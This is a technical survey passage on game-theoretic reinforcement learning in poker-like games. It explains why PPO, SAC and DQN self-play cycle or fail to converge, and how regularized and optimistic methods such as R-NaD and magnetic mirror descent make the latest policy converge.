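PPO and SAC don't keep an average policy. Both were designed for a single learner in an environment that follows fixed rules, such as a simulated robot or an Atari game. In self-play, each copy of the learner treats the other as part of its environment, so that environment changes whenever the other copy updates.

### How PPO updates a policy

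*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes PPO as a loop. The program plays a batch of episodes with its current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates how good each action was, makes several passes of gradient ascent over the batch, and starts again with the new policy.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player bluffs with the Jack 30% of the time and the second player calls with the Queen 20% of the time. With the Jack, checking loses 1 chip, bluffing loses 0.8 chips on average, and the current mixture of the two loses 0.94.

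The advantage estimate compares what happened with what the program expected. A second network, the critic, learns the value $V(s)$, which is the average reward from state $s$ onward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how far the advantage estimate relies on actual results rather than the critic's predictions. When both are 1, the estimate in Kuhn poker is the chips won minus the chips the critic predicted. A bluff that makes an opponent holding the Queen fold gets $1-(-0.94)=1.94$. A called bluff gets −1.06, and a check gets −0.06.

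PPO then measures how far the new policy has moved, using the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The ratio starts at 1. If the bluffing rate rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the ratio for a bluff is 1.2. The program maximises the batch average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr),$$

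where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

In the example, successful bluffs push the bluffing rate up until it reaches 0.36. Above that, their term is flat and contributes no gradient. Failed bluffs have a negative advantage, and the minimum keeps their full penalty, so they still push the rate down. With a large batch and enough passes, the update stops at 0.36. Near $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the clipped and unclipped objectives are the same to first order, so clipping limits how far an update goes but doesn't change its initial direction.

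Limiting the step makes a big difference when there is one learner. Schulman and colleagues averaged scores over seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$.

PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the objective. This quantity is largest when all actions are equally likely. Schulman and colleagues suggested the bonus to ensure exploration but left it out of the robot tests.

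All of this assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed. The advantages are estimated against the policy the opponent used in the batch, but by the end of the update that policy has changed too. The critic has the same problem because it learned its values from hands against earlier opponents.

More fundamentally, PPO can make a policy more exploitable even when it correctly improves the policy against the current opponent. Suppose the first player bets the King 60% of the time and calls with the Queen at the matching rate, so the equilibrium bluffing rate is 0.2. Raising the bluffing rate from 0.30 to 0.36 earns an extra 0.004 chips per hand against the current opponent, but it also raises a worst-case opponent's gain over the value of the game from 0.033 to 0.053 chips per hand.

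### How SAC updates a policy

*Soft Actor-Critic* introduced the method of the same name (SAC) in January 2018, and Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues refined it that December in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy in every state it visits. As the temperature $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward.

1. The program plays with its current policy and stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
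2. It draws random transitions from the buffer and trains a critic to predict soft action values, which count future entropy as reward. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\bigl[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr]$.
3. It moves the policy toward probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$.
4. It raises or lowers $\alpha$ to bring the average entropy to a chosen target.

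SAC makes the critic more reliable by training two critics and using the lower estimate, and by computing the targets with slowly updated copies of both.

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how sharply the policy reacts to small differences in value. If the second player calls with the Queen 30% of the time, bluffing with the Jack is worth 0.05 chips more than checking. If we ignore entropy from later decisions, the target bluffing rate in step 3 is 62% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 99% at $\alpha=0.01$. If the calling rate rises to 40%, those targets fall to 27% and almost zero.

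Haarnoja and colleagues designed SAC for continuous actions such as motor commands. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapted it to games with a fixed list of moves. In this version, the critic outputs a value for each action and the policy outputs its probability, so the program can calculate expected values over actions exactly. The original had to estimate them from samples.

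An entropy target chosen for Atari can be too high for poker. Christodoulou set the target for Atari to 98% of the maximum, which with two actions means choosing each between 42% and 58% of the time. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the second player has a single right action in four of their six information states. A program with the Atari target would choose between its actions almost evenly against any opponent.

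Discrete SAC can also struggle without an opponent. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that it underestimates action values and performs unstably in discrete settings, so a bad SAC result in poker isn't necessarily caused by the game.

The convergence proof for SAC depends on a fixed environment. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that, with fixed transition probabilities and finitely many actions, alternating exact versions of steps 2 and 3 reaches the best policy for the entropy-adjusted reward. They also note that the policy with the highest ordinary reward in a fully observed environment is deterministic. SAC's randomness is meant for exploration and robustness, not to produce the mixing that poker requires.

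The replay buffer relies on the same assumption. Old transitions still show how a robot's legs move, but in self-play the reward for a bluff depends on the opponent's strategy at the time. Suppose half of the buffered bluffs faced an opponent who called with the Queen 10% of the time, and the other half faced the current opponent, who calls with it 50% of the time. The critic learns the value of bluffing against an opponent who calls 30% of the time, so it rates bluffing above checking, even though bluffing is worth 0.25 chips less than checking against the current opponent.

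### Neural fictitious self-play and deep Q-learning in Leduc

The first well-known deep learning results in Leduc predate both algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) combined fictitious play with deep Q-learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values from a replay buffer and plays the highest-valued action, apart from some random exploration.

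In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each player has two networks. A Q-network uses a memory of recent play to learn a best response to the opponent's average behaviour. The other network imitates the player's own past best responses, so it approximates the player's average policy. Before each hand, the player chooses the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise.

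Players use their best response with probability 0.1 so that the second network has best-response hands to imitate. If they always played their average policies, the Q-networks would still learn from the right opponents, but there would be no such hands. These hands go into a separate memory that uses reservoir sampling, which gives every action since the start of training the same chance of still being there. Fictitious play needs the average over the whole run, and a memory of only the latest hands would give an average of recent play.

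For Leduc, Heinrich and Silver tuned the settings by hand on a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The best-response memory held 200,000 entries and the imitation memory 2 million. The average policy reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips per hand. An exact version of fictitious play for game trees typically takes about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. When they repeated the experiment with other network sizes, larger networks did better.

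They also changed parts of the method one at a time. Training diverged when the imitation memory kept only recent hands, and progress stalled when players used the best-response network half the time instead of a tenth.

To test ordinary DQN, Heinrich and Silver set NFSP's best-response probability to 1, so the imitation network still recorded the average policy but no longer influenced play. They tried 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type, and compared the best one with NFSP. DQN's latest policy was highly exploitable, and its average policy didn't approach equilibrium either.

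The average policy's failure is more informative than the latest policy's. The latest policy always picks the highest-valued action, so it can't mix actions and was bound to do badly. The average can mix, but the guarantee for fictitious play applies only when players respond to each other's averages. DQN players respond to the experience in their buffers, all of which came from play against greedy opponents. Heinrich and Silver attributed the failure to this experience being highly correlated over time and covering few situations. In NFSP, the opponents change slowly because they mostly play their averages. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

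The NFSP experiments in limit Texas hold'em measured results against other programs instead of exploitability. NFSP's average policy lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand to SmooCT, a program from the 2014 computer poker competition. A deterministic version, which always took the average policy's most likely action, lost only about 20. Deterministic policies are generally easier to exploit, so results against a particular opponent can be a poor guide to a policy's distance from equilibrium.

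### Actor-critic methods in Kuhn and Leduc

Two years later, policy gradient methods did much better than DQN had. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) compared four of them with NFSP. All four are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic).

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns the value of each state and compares the result of the sampled action with it.
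- QPG learns a value for each action and updates on all the actions at once.
- RPG treats each positive advantage as a regret and tries to reduce the total.
- RMPG uses only the positive advantages to weight the update, in imitation of regret matching.

The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. Training included an entropy bonus and several critic updates for every policy update. Runs lasted about 8 million hands in Kuhn and 16 million in Leduc. Srinivasan and colleagues scored the latest policy for the actor-critic methods and the average policy for NFSP.

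In two-player Leduc, NFSP improved faster at first, but the new methods eventually reached a similar NashConv (the undivided duality gap). All of them improved significantly faster than A2C, though RMPG seemed to level off. Against a fixed opponent that played the average policy from 500 iterations of CFR, QPG and RPG scored higher than A2C and, in the long run, higher than NFSP.

So the latest policy of a fairly ordinary policy gradient method had roughly matched an average policy from a method designed for these games. But the policy's learning rate fell to zero over 20 million steps, which would stop the policy from changing wherever it was. A curve that flattens out under this schedule therefore isn't evidence that the method would otherwise have stayed there. Performing similarly to NFSP also left plenty of room for improvement. When Lanctot and colleagues compared NFSP and the policy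 gradient methods in Leduc in 2019, the best individual run reached an exploitability of about 0.2, more than three times Heinrich and Silver's 0.06.

The theory in the 2018 paper didn't hold up. Srinivasan and colleagues first reported that total regret for a table-based version of the method grew only as $\sqrt K$ over $K$ updates, which would have been enough for the average policy to reach equilibrium. In a 2020 revision, they added a term proportional to $K$ to both main bounds, so average regret can stay above zero forever. They also state there that the methods may not converge to a Nash equilibrium. The experimental results didn't depend on the theorem, but it no longer explained them.

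### Neural replicator dynamics

Policy gradient methods have another weakness, which has nothing to do with circling the equilibrium. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, traced it to the softmax, the function that most networks use to turn scores into probabilities. Each action $a$ has a score $y(a)$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{y(a)}$. With one state and exact payoffs, the policy gradient changes the score by

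$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl[q(a)-v\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $q(a)$ the action value and $v$ the policy's average value. Because of the factor $\pi(a)$, an action with probability 0.01 gains score a hundred times more slowly than its advantage alone would imply. A player who has almost given up bluffing takes a long time to resume when the opponent stops calling.

Hennes and colleagues removed the factor $\pi(a)$ and called the result neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, after a model from evolutionary biology. In a game with one decision, NeuRD is the same as multiplicative weights, so its average policy is guaranteed to approach equilibrium, but its latest policy cycles, as theorists had proved for multiplicative weights.

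They demonstrated the problem with a coin-matching game. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third action that always loses. The total regret of the softmax policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the step size was tuned for each game length. With multiplicative weights, total regret stayed constant. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, even the average of the policy gradient's policies failed to reach equilibrium, because averaging only works for a method that has low regret.

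In Leduc poker, with tables instead of neural networks, NeuRD's average policy got closer to equilibrium, and faster, than the policy gradient's average policy. The step size for each method could be any of the same nine values.

They considered averaging too complicated for neural networks, so they scored the latest policy. To make it settle, they added an entropy reward to the action values, following a theorem from *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They trained 40 networks per method on Kuhn, Leduc and a small version of the bidding card game Goofspiel, and tuned the strength of the entropy reward separately for each method. They also flipped the sign of all rewards partway through training without resetting the networks. NeuRD converged faster in all three games, finished closer to equilibrium, and was less sensitive to the strength of the entropy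 reward.

### Why the latest policy fails

These experiments and the earlier theorems point to six separate causes, with very different amounts of support.

| Cause | Methods affected | Evidence by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy cannot mix | DQN | Proved, and measured in Leduc |
| Joint updates circle the equilibrium | Policy gradients, including PPO | Proved for simple exact updates; an inference for PPO with networks |
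| The entropy bonus is too small to stop the circling | PPO and other policy gradients | Conjecture |
| The replay buffer holds outdated opponents | SAC, DQN | Conjecture |
| Rare actions recover slowly | Softmax policy gradients | Derived exactly, and measured |
| Sampling noise and network error | All | Measured with artificial noise |

In Kuhn poker, the first player's best deterministic policy loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand against a best-responding opponent. Every deterministic policy for the second player loses at least 1/6 against such an opponent. Any pair of deterministic policies therefore has an exploitability of at least 1/6 of a chip, however long training lasts. PPO and SAC don't have this limit because both can represent any mixture of actions.

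The main theoretical objection to PPO is that the players' policies circle the equilibrium instead of converging to it. In the $xy$ game, every step of length $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared distance from equilibrium. Clipping makes the steps shorter, which slows this growth but doesn't bring the players any closer. For example, a hundred steps of length 0.01 add 0.01 in total, compared with 1 for a single step of length 1. If clipping caps each player's change separately, the path in the limit of very small steps is roughly a diamond around the equilibrium instead of a circle.

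An entropy bonus can pull the players inward. Suppose it shrinks both $x$ and $y$ by a fraction $\eta\alpha$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus. The squared distance then changes by a factor of $(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$ per step. With $\eta=0.1$, the factor is 1.008 at a strength of 0.01, so the players still spiral outward, but it falls to 0.990 at a strength of 0.1, so they spiral inward. None of these early experiments tested whether this explains PPO's results in poker, but Rudolph and colleagues later noted that the settings known to work use more entropy than is usual with a single learner.

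The effect of old opponents in a replay buffer is harder to predict. Fictitious play is designed to respond to the average of past opponents, so old data could help. But SAC plays its latest response instead of an average of its responses, and delayed feedback could make it overshoot. Heinrich and Silver's best DQN run used a memory of recent play rather than a sample from the whole run, but this is weak evidence about the cause because DQN failed with both types of memory.

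Noise matters because action values are nearly equal close to equilibrium. At a calling rate of 30%, the result of a single bluff has a standard deviation of about 1.4 chips, while the average results of bluffing and checking differ by only 0.05 chips. If the first player bluffs with a fifth of their Jacks, it takes about 12,000 hands to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Hennes and colleagues used batches of 256 hands, which would each contain about 17 such bluffs. A critic can pool many batches, but the older batches come from play against earlier versions of the opponent.

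This kind of error probably can't explain a disastrous policy. An opponent who calls 30% of the time gives up only 1/60 of a chip per hand, so noise near equilibrium does little harm. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best responses in exact fictitious play, more noise gave worse results, but every run stayed stable and kept improving. In another exact test, players who responded only to the opponent's latest policy didn't converge, even though the test had no network or sampling error.

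### The belief that plain self-play fails

By the end of this period, many researchers believed that deep reinforcement learning needed an averaging method or some other game-theoretic addition to work in games like poker. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that independent learners fail to find optimal stochastic policies. In 2024, *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) still described deep reinforcement learning as tending to get "trapped in cycles" in such games.

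Liu and colleagues give a second reason for doubt, which is that ordinary action values leave out CFR's counterfactual weights. When the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet, the weight is $(b+k)/6$, so CFR gives that decision little weight when the opponent rarely bets. A learner that leaves out these weights loses CFR's guarantee but won't necessarily fail.

The evidence that the latest policy fails to reach equilibrium was good for DQN but much thinner for policy gradient methods. DQN's latest policy couldn't mix, and its average policy also failed in all 12 settings that Heinrich and Silver tried. For policy gradient methods, the theorems on cycling covered idealised updates, usually without an entropy bonus, and in the 2018 experiments the latest policies of QPG and RPG did about as well as NFSP's average policy. Lanctot and colleagues also describe exploitability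 descent, a 2019 method that trains each policy by gradient steps against a best-responding opponent. With this method, the policies themselves converge. This suggests that the problem comes from two learners adapting to each other, and that gradient updates can find a mixed policy when the opponent is a best response.

None of these three studies tested PPO or SAC in poker, though Srinivasan and colleagues borrowed a reward-rescaling method from PPO.

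## 2021–2023: Update rules whose latest policy converges

In the $xy$ game, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward, but shrinking both numbers slightly at every step can turn the spiral inward. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers built update rules on this idea and proved that the latest policy converges. Most of these rules penalise a player for moving away from a reference policy. Other rules do not change the game and have each player respond to a forecast of the opponent's next policy.

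### Putting the penalty in the rewards

Perolat, Munos and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, the paper that extended the recurrence argument to sequential games. Each player has a reference policy $\rho$. When the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first player's reward changes from $r$ to

$$r-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)},$$

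where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and earns a credit for choosing one less often. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the first player's reference policy bluffs with the Jack 25% of the time, and the current policy bluffs 50% of the time. Each bluff then costs an extra 0.14 chips, and each check with the Jack earns an extra 0.08. The second player receives whatever the first player pays, so the game stays zero-sum.

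In ordinary Kuhn poker, a player who bluffs too often keeps doing so until the opponent starts to call more, whereas the penalty corrects the player directly. Perolat and colleagues proved that, with the reference policy $\rho$ fixed, the policies approach an equilibrium of the changed game exponentially fast in continuous time. This usually isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because the players are still penalized for departing from $\rho$. They therefore make the resulting policy the new reference policy and start again. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes this as solving a sequence of regularized games whose solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original one. The method became known as regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD.

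In 2022 a larger team used R-NaD to train DeepNash, which reached human-level play at Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. DeepNash updated its policy with neural replicator dynamics, the variant of policy gradient that lets rare actions recover quickly. The convergence proof assumes that every round ends with an exact solution of the changed game, as *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it doesn't cover programs like DeepNash.

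Yu and colleagues also tested which part of R-NaD limits it. They kept the reward penalty and the resets but replaced neural replicator dynamics with PPO. This sometimes worsened results in the smallest games, including Kuhn and Leduc, but it substantially improved them in larger games, so the reward penalty wasn't the main problem there.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues put the penalty in the policy update instead of the rewards. If $q_t(a)$ is the action value under the current policies, their rule is

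$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Bigl\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Bigr\}.$$

The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and the middle term pulls it towards $\rho$, which they call the magnet. The strength $\alpha$ is the temperature. Without the middle term, the rule is multiplicative weights. They named the full version magnetic mirror descent (MMD), and its solution has a simple formula:

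$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Bigl[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Bigr]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Suppose three actions have equal values and the current policy plays them with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Multiplicative weights would leave the policy unchanged. With a uniform magnet and $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, MMD raises the probability of each rare action to about 0.0105 in one update. With repeated updates, all three probabilities converge to 1/3.

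MMD also gives less weight to older payoffs, whereas multiplicative weights counts them all equally. The exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ shrinks the accumulated total at each update. With $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, a payoff from 100 updates ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

When the magnet is uniform, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the pull toward the magnet is equivalent to an entropy bonus. MMD with a uniform magnet therefore rewards randomness and discourages large policy changes, as does PPO with an entropy bonus. The main difference is that PPO clips its objective instead of penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

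### Why the policies stop circling

For the $xy$ game, MMD uses squared distance instead of KL divergence. With the magnet at the equilibrium $(0,0)$, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{x_t+\eta y_t}{1+\eta\alpha},\qquad y_{t+1}=\frac{y_t-\eta x_t}{1+\eta\alpha}.$$

The gradient part multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, as before, and the division then reduces it by a factor of $(1+\eta\alpha)^2$. With $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $1.01/1.0201$, or about 0.990. Over 1,000 steps the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145, the same factor by which it grew without the magnet.

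This works because the $xy$ game itself pushes the players neither toward the equilibrium nor away from it, while the magnet pulls them inward. A small gradient step in the game moves in the direction $(y,-x)$, which is at right angles to the line between the equilibrium and the current point $(x,y)$ because the dot product, $xy-yx$, is zero. The players' gains and losses cancel in the same way in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action. The magnet's pull is proportional to the distance from the regularized equilibrium. The combined system is strongly monotone, which roughly means that the inward pull never vanishes before the players reach the regularized equilibrium.

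Sokota and colleagues proved a general version. Let $z_t$ be the pair of policies, $z_*$ the equilibrium with the magnet in place, and $D$ the distance measure in the update (KL divergence, or half the squared distance). If $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, then

$$D(z_*,z_{t+1})\le\Bigl(\frac1{1+\eta\alpha}\Bigr)^{t}D(z_*,z_1).$$

The constant $L$ bounds how fast the payoffs of a player's actions change as the opponent's policy changes. In a game written as a table of payoffs between −1 and 1, $L$ is at most 1, so the step size can be as large as the temperature. At $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, the distance measure at least halves every 70 updates.

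The step size is limited because each update uses payoffs at the old policies, and those payoffs are slightly out of date by the time the players reach the new ones. In the proof, this error has two parts. The penalty for moving away from the current policy offsets one of them. The other is proportional to $\eta^2L^2$, and the magnet's pull, which is proportional to $\eta\alpha$, can offset it only if $\eta^2L^2\le\eta\alpha$. This condition is a little stricter than the $xy$ game requires. At $\alpha=0.1$ the theorem allows steps up to 0.1, but the players converge for any step size below about 0.2.

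For poker, Sokota and colleagues applied the theorem to the sequence form, which lists, for each action, the product of the probabilities of the player's own choices up to and including that action. If the first player checks the Queen 90% of the time and then calls half of the bets, the entry for calling is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In this form, the expected payoff is linear in each player's policy, as it is in a payoff table, and the theorem applies with a suitably weighted entropy penalty.

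The theorem doesn't cover MMD when it is applied to action probabilities at one information state at a time, which is what a neural network usually outputs. Sokota and colleagues tested this form with tables and exact action values in Kuhn, Leduc and two other small games, using a step size of $\alpha/10$, and it still converged. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) takes its update for training language models from MMD because MMD's latest policy converges quickly.

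### The bias from a fixed magnet

The point $z_*$ that the players converge to may not be an equilibrium of the original game. If the magnet in the $xy$ game is moved to $(0.5,0)$, with $\eta=\alpha=0.1$ as before, the players converge to about $(0.005,-0.050)$ instead of $(0,0)$. At that point the magnet pulls $x$ up with a strength of $0.1\times(0.5-0.005)$, or about 0.05, and the negative value of $y$ pushes it down equally hard.

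With a uniform magnet and an entropy penalty, the limit in a one-decision game is a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$, so better actions are more likely but every action has some chance of being chosen. In games with several decisions, the theorem concerns entropy over whole deterministic policies. Applying the formula separately at each information state gives what is called an agent quantal response equilibrium, which is generally a different pair of policies.

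The bias is easy to calculate for part of Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player always bets the King, and every other decision is fixed at its equilibrium value except bluffing with the Jack and calling with the Queen, whose rates should both be 1/3. Applying the formula to each of these two decisions gives the following rates.

| Temperature $\alpha$ (chips) | Bluffs with the Jack | Calls with the Queen | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
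|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 54.6% | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 31.3% | 38.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 33.0% | 33.8% | 0.0006 |

The entropy bonus pushes rates toward 50%, but at the two lower temperatures the first player bluffs slightly less often than at equilibrium. This is because the second player calls too often, which makes bluffing less profitable.

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but slows the guaranteed convergence, because the largest allowed step shrinks with the temperature. With $L=1$, the halving time grows from 70 updates at $\alpha=0.1$ to about 6,900 at $\alpha=0.01$. Yu and colleagues found a related trade-off with neural networks in Kuhn and Leduc. When they varied the regularization strength, MMD's final exploitability was highest at both ends of the range. They attribute the poor results at the low end to training noise, and those at the high end to the distance between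 the regularized equilibrium and the true one. A strength of 0.2 worked well in both games.

### Moving the magnet or lowering the temperature

The bias disappears if the magnet moves to each new limit. In the $xy$ example, the players have just converged to $(0.005,-0.050)$. If the magnet moves there, the next limit is about $(-0.005,-0.001)$, which is about ten times closer to equilibrium. Each further move divides the distance by about ten, so three moves reduce it from 0.05 to 0.00005. Once the magnet is at the equilibrium, players who reach it stay there.

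Reaching a distance of 0.005 with the magnet still at $(0.5,0)$ would require a temperature of 0.01, which would make convergence about a hundred times slower. Moving the magnet once reaches the same distance at the original speed. Sokota and colleagues tested both approaches on small games. According to *EMAgnet* (2026), which introduces a magnet built from averaged network weights, moving the magnet converged faster in those tests than annealing (lowering) the temperature.

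Two recent papers that share an author disagree about whether MMD has been proved to converge when the magnet switches or the temperature falls. Holeček and Lisý write that they know of no convergence result for either case. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, write that both changes eventually lead to a Nash equilibrium when the policies are in payoff-table or sequence form.

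For a switching magnet, a proof does exist. Yu and colleagues studied a procedure that runs MMD until it converges, moves the magnet to the result, and repeats. If $\rho$ is the old magnet, $\rho'$ the new one and $z^*$ an equilibrium of the original game, they showed that

$$D(z^*,\rho)\ge D(z^*,\rho')+D(\rho',\rho).$$

In the $xy$ example this is Pythagoras' theorem. The original squared distance from equilibrium (0.25) equals the new squared distance (0.0025) plus the squared length of the move (0.2475). Every move therefore brings the magnet closer to equilibrium, and the magnet stays still only if it is already there. They used this to prove that the sequence of magnets converges to a Nash equilibrium.

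The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, but only when each policy is a mixture of complete deterministic policies. It assumes that every round runs to convergence and gives no convergence rate. With an entropy penalty, it also requires an equilibrium that gives every deterministic policy nonzero probability, and Kuhn poker has none. A squared-distance penalty removes this requirement, so the theorem then covers Kuhn poker.

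Sokota and colleagues' theorem implies that MMD's exploitability goes to zero if the temperature is lowered slowly, in stages. One can run MMD at a fixed temperature until it is very close to its limit, halve the temperature, and repeat. This works because, with a uniform magnet and an entropy penalty, a player with $n$ actions can gain at most $\alpha\log n$ by deviating from the regularized equilibrium at temperature $\alpha$, since the KL divergence from uniform is never more than $\log n$. The argument doesn't cover a schedule that lowers the temperature at every update, or a magnet that trails slightly behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tested both but didn't prove that either converges.

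Kubicek and colleagues are right that convergence results exist, but the two papers they cite don't contain all of them. One proves convergence for R-NaD, and the other only tests moving magnets and falling temperatures for MMD. Holeček and Lisý's statement holds for gradual changes, but not for a magnet that moves only after each round has converged. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) gives a stronger guarantee for a close relative of MMD. This method also pulls the policy towards a reference that moves from time to time, and the paper proves that the latest policy converges even when the players' feedback is noisy. Yu and colleagues list the convergence rate as $\log T/\sqrt T$.

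Kubicek and colleagues add a bound on the duality gap of the regularized equilibrium when the magnet is fixed. If the magnet has a gap of $\varepsilon$ and no payoff is larger than $M$ in size, the equilibrium's gap is at most $\varepsilon+M\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\alpha}$. They use this to justify further training from a good policy during play. The bound is loose, though. With $M=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a magnet whose gap is 0.0001, it is 0.063, more than 600 times the magnet's gap.

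### Forecasting the opponent

Optimistic methods remove the spiral without a magnet by assuming that the opponent's latest change will repeat. Suppose the second player's rate of calling with the Queen has just risen from 20% to 30%. An ordinary learner sees that a bluff with the Jack still earns 0.05 chips more than a check, and bluffs more. An optimistic learner updates as if the calling rate were already 40%, where bluffing earns 0.1 chips less than checking, and so bluffs less. In the $xy$ game the rule is

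$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step using an ordinary update, calculate their gradients at the new point, then go back and take the real step using those gradients. From $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the trial step leads to $(1,-0.1)$ and the real step leads to $(0.99,-0.1)$, which is closer to the equilibrium than the starting point. Each update needs two gradient calculations, whereas optimism needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient.

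At this step size, both methods multiply the squared distance by about 0.990 per step in the long run, the same as MMD with $\alpha=0.1$. They also converge to the equilibrium of the original game, so there is no bias to remove. But the forecast amplifies noise, which matters when a program learns from sampled hands. If successive gradient estimates have independent errors, doubling the latest and subtracting the one before gives an estimate with five times the variance.

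Lee and colleagues extended optimistic methods to sequential games with exact payoffs. They proved that the latest policy converges for optimistic mirror descent with any strongly convex penalty whose gradient is continuous over the whole policy space, including at its edges. Squared distance qualifies but entropy doesn't, because its gradient becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero. Their proofs for two entropy-based versions instead require the game to have only one equilibrium. Under that condition, one converges exponentially fast, and they proved a rate of $1/t$ for the other.

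In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Kuhn poker, the latest policies of all the optimistic methods converged exponentially and did much better than the average policy of CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization. The entropy-based methods did well even though their theorem doesn't cover Kuhn poker, where the first player has a line of equilibria. In Leduc, CFR+ did best, though the optimistic methods were still converging. Lee and colleagues used much larger steps in Leduc than their theorems allow, because steps of the permitted size took too many iterations to show any improvement.

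Forecasting doesn't rescue every method, though. In rock-paper-scissors, Lee and colleagues saw optimistic versions of CFR diverge, just as ordinary CFR can.

### When the latest policy takes arbitrarily long

A proof that the latest policy converges eventually may say little about a run of realistic length. Cai and colleagues discuss a striking case that appeared in a 2024 paper. One player chooses a row and wants to minimise the payoff, and the other chooses a column and wants to maximise it. The payoffs are

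$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. At equilibrium, the row player chooses the bottom row with probability $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which is about 1% when $\delta=0.01$, and the column player mixes almost evenly. Under optimistic multiplicative weights, the latest policies eventually converge. But after a number of updates at least proportional to $1/\delta$, they reach a point where the duality gap is still large. Making $\delta$ smaller postpones this point, which is why the latest policy has no shared bound.

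The delay comes from the method's long memory. The column player soon favours the right column, so the row player keeps accumulating evidence for the top row. While the row player almost always chooses the top row, the column player's payoffs from the two columns differ by only $\delta$, so the column player takes roughly $1/\delta$ updates to switch to the left column. By then the bottom row has become the better choice, but its probability is tiny and its past payoffs are poor. The row player needs roughly another $1/\delta$ updates to offset those payoffs, and the column player can exploit them throughout those updates.

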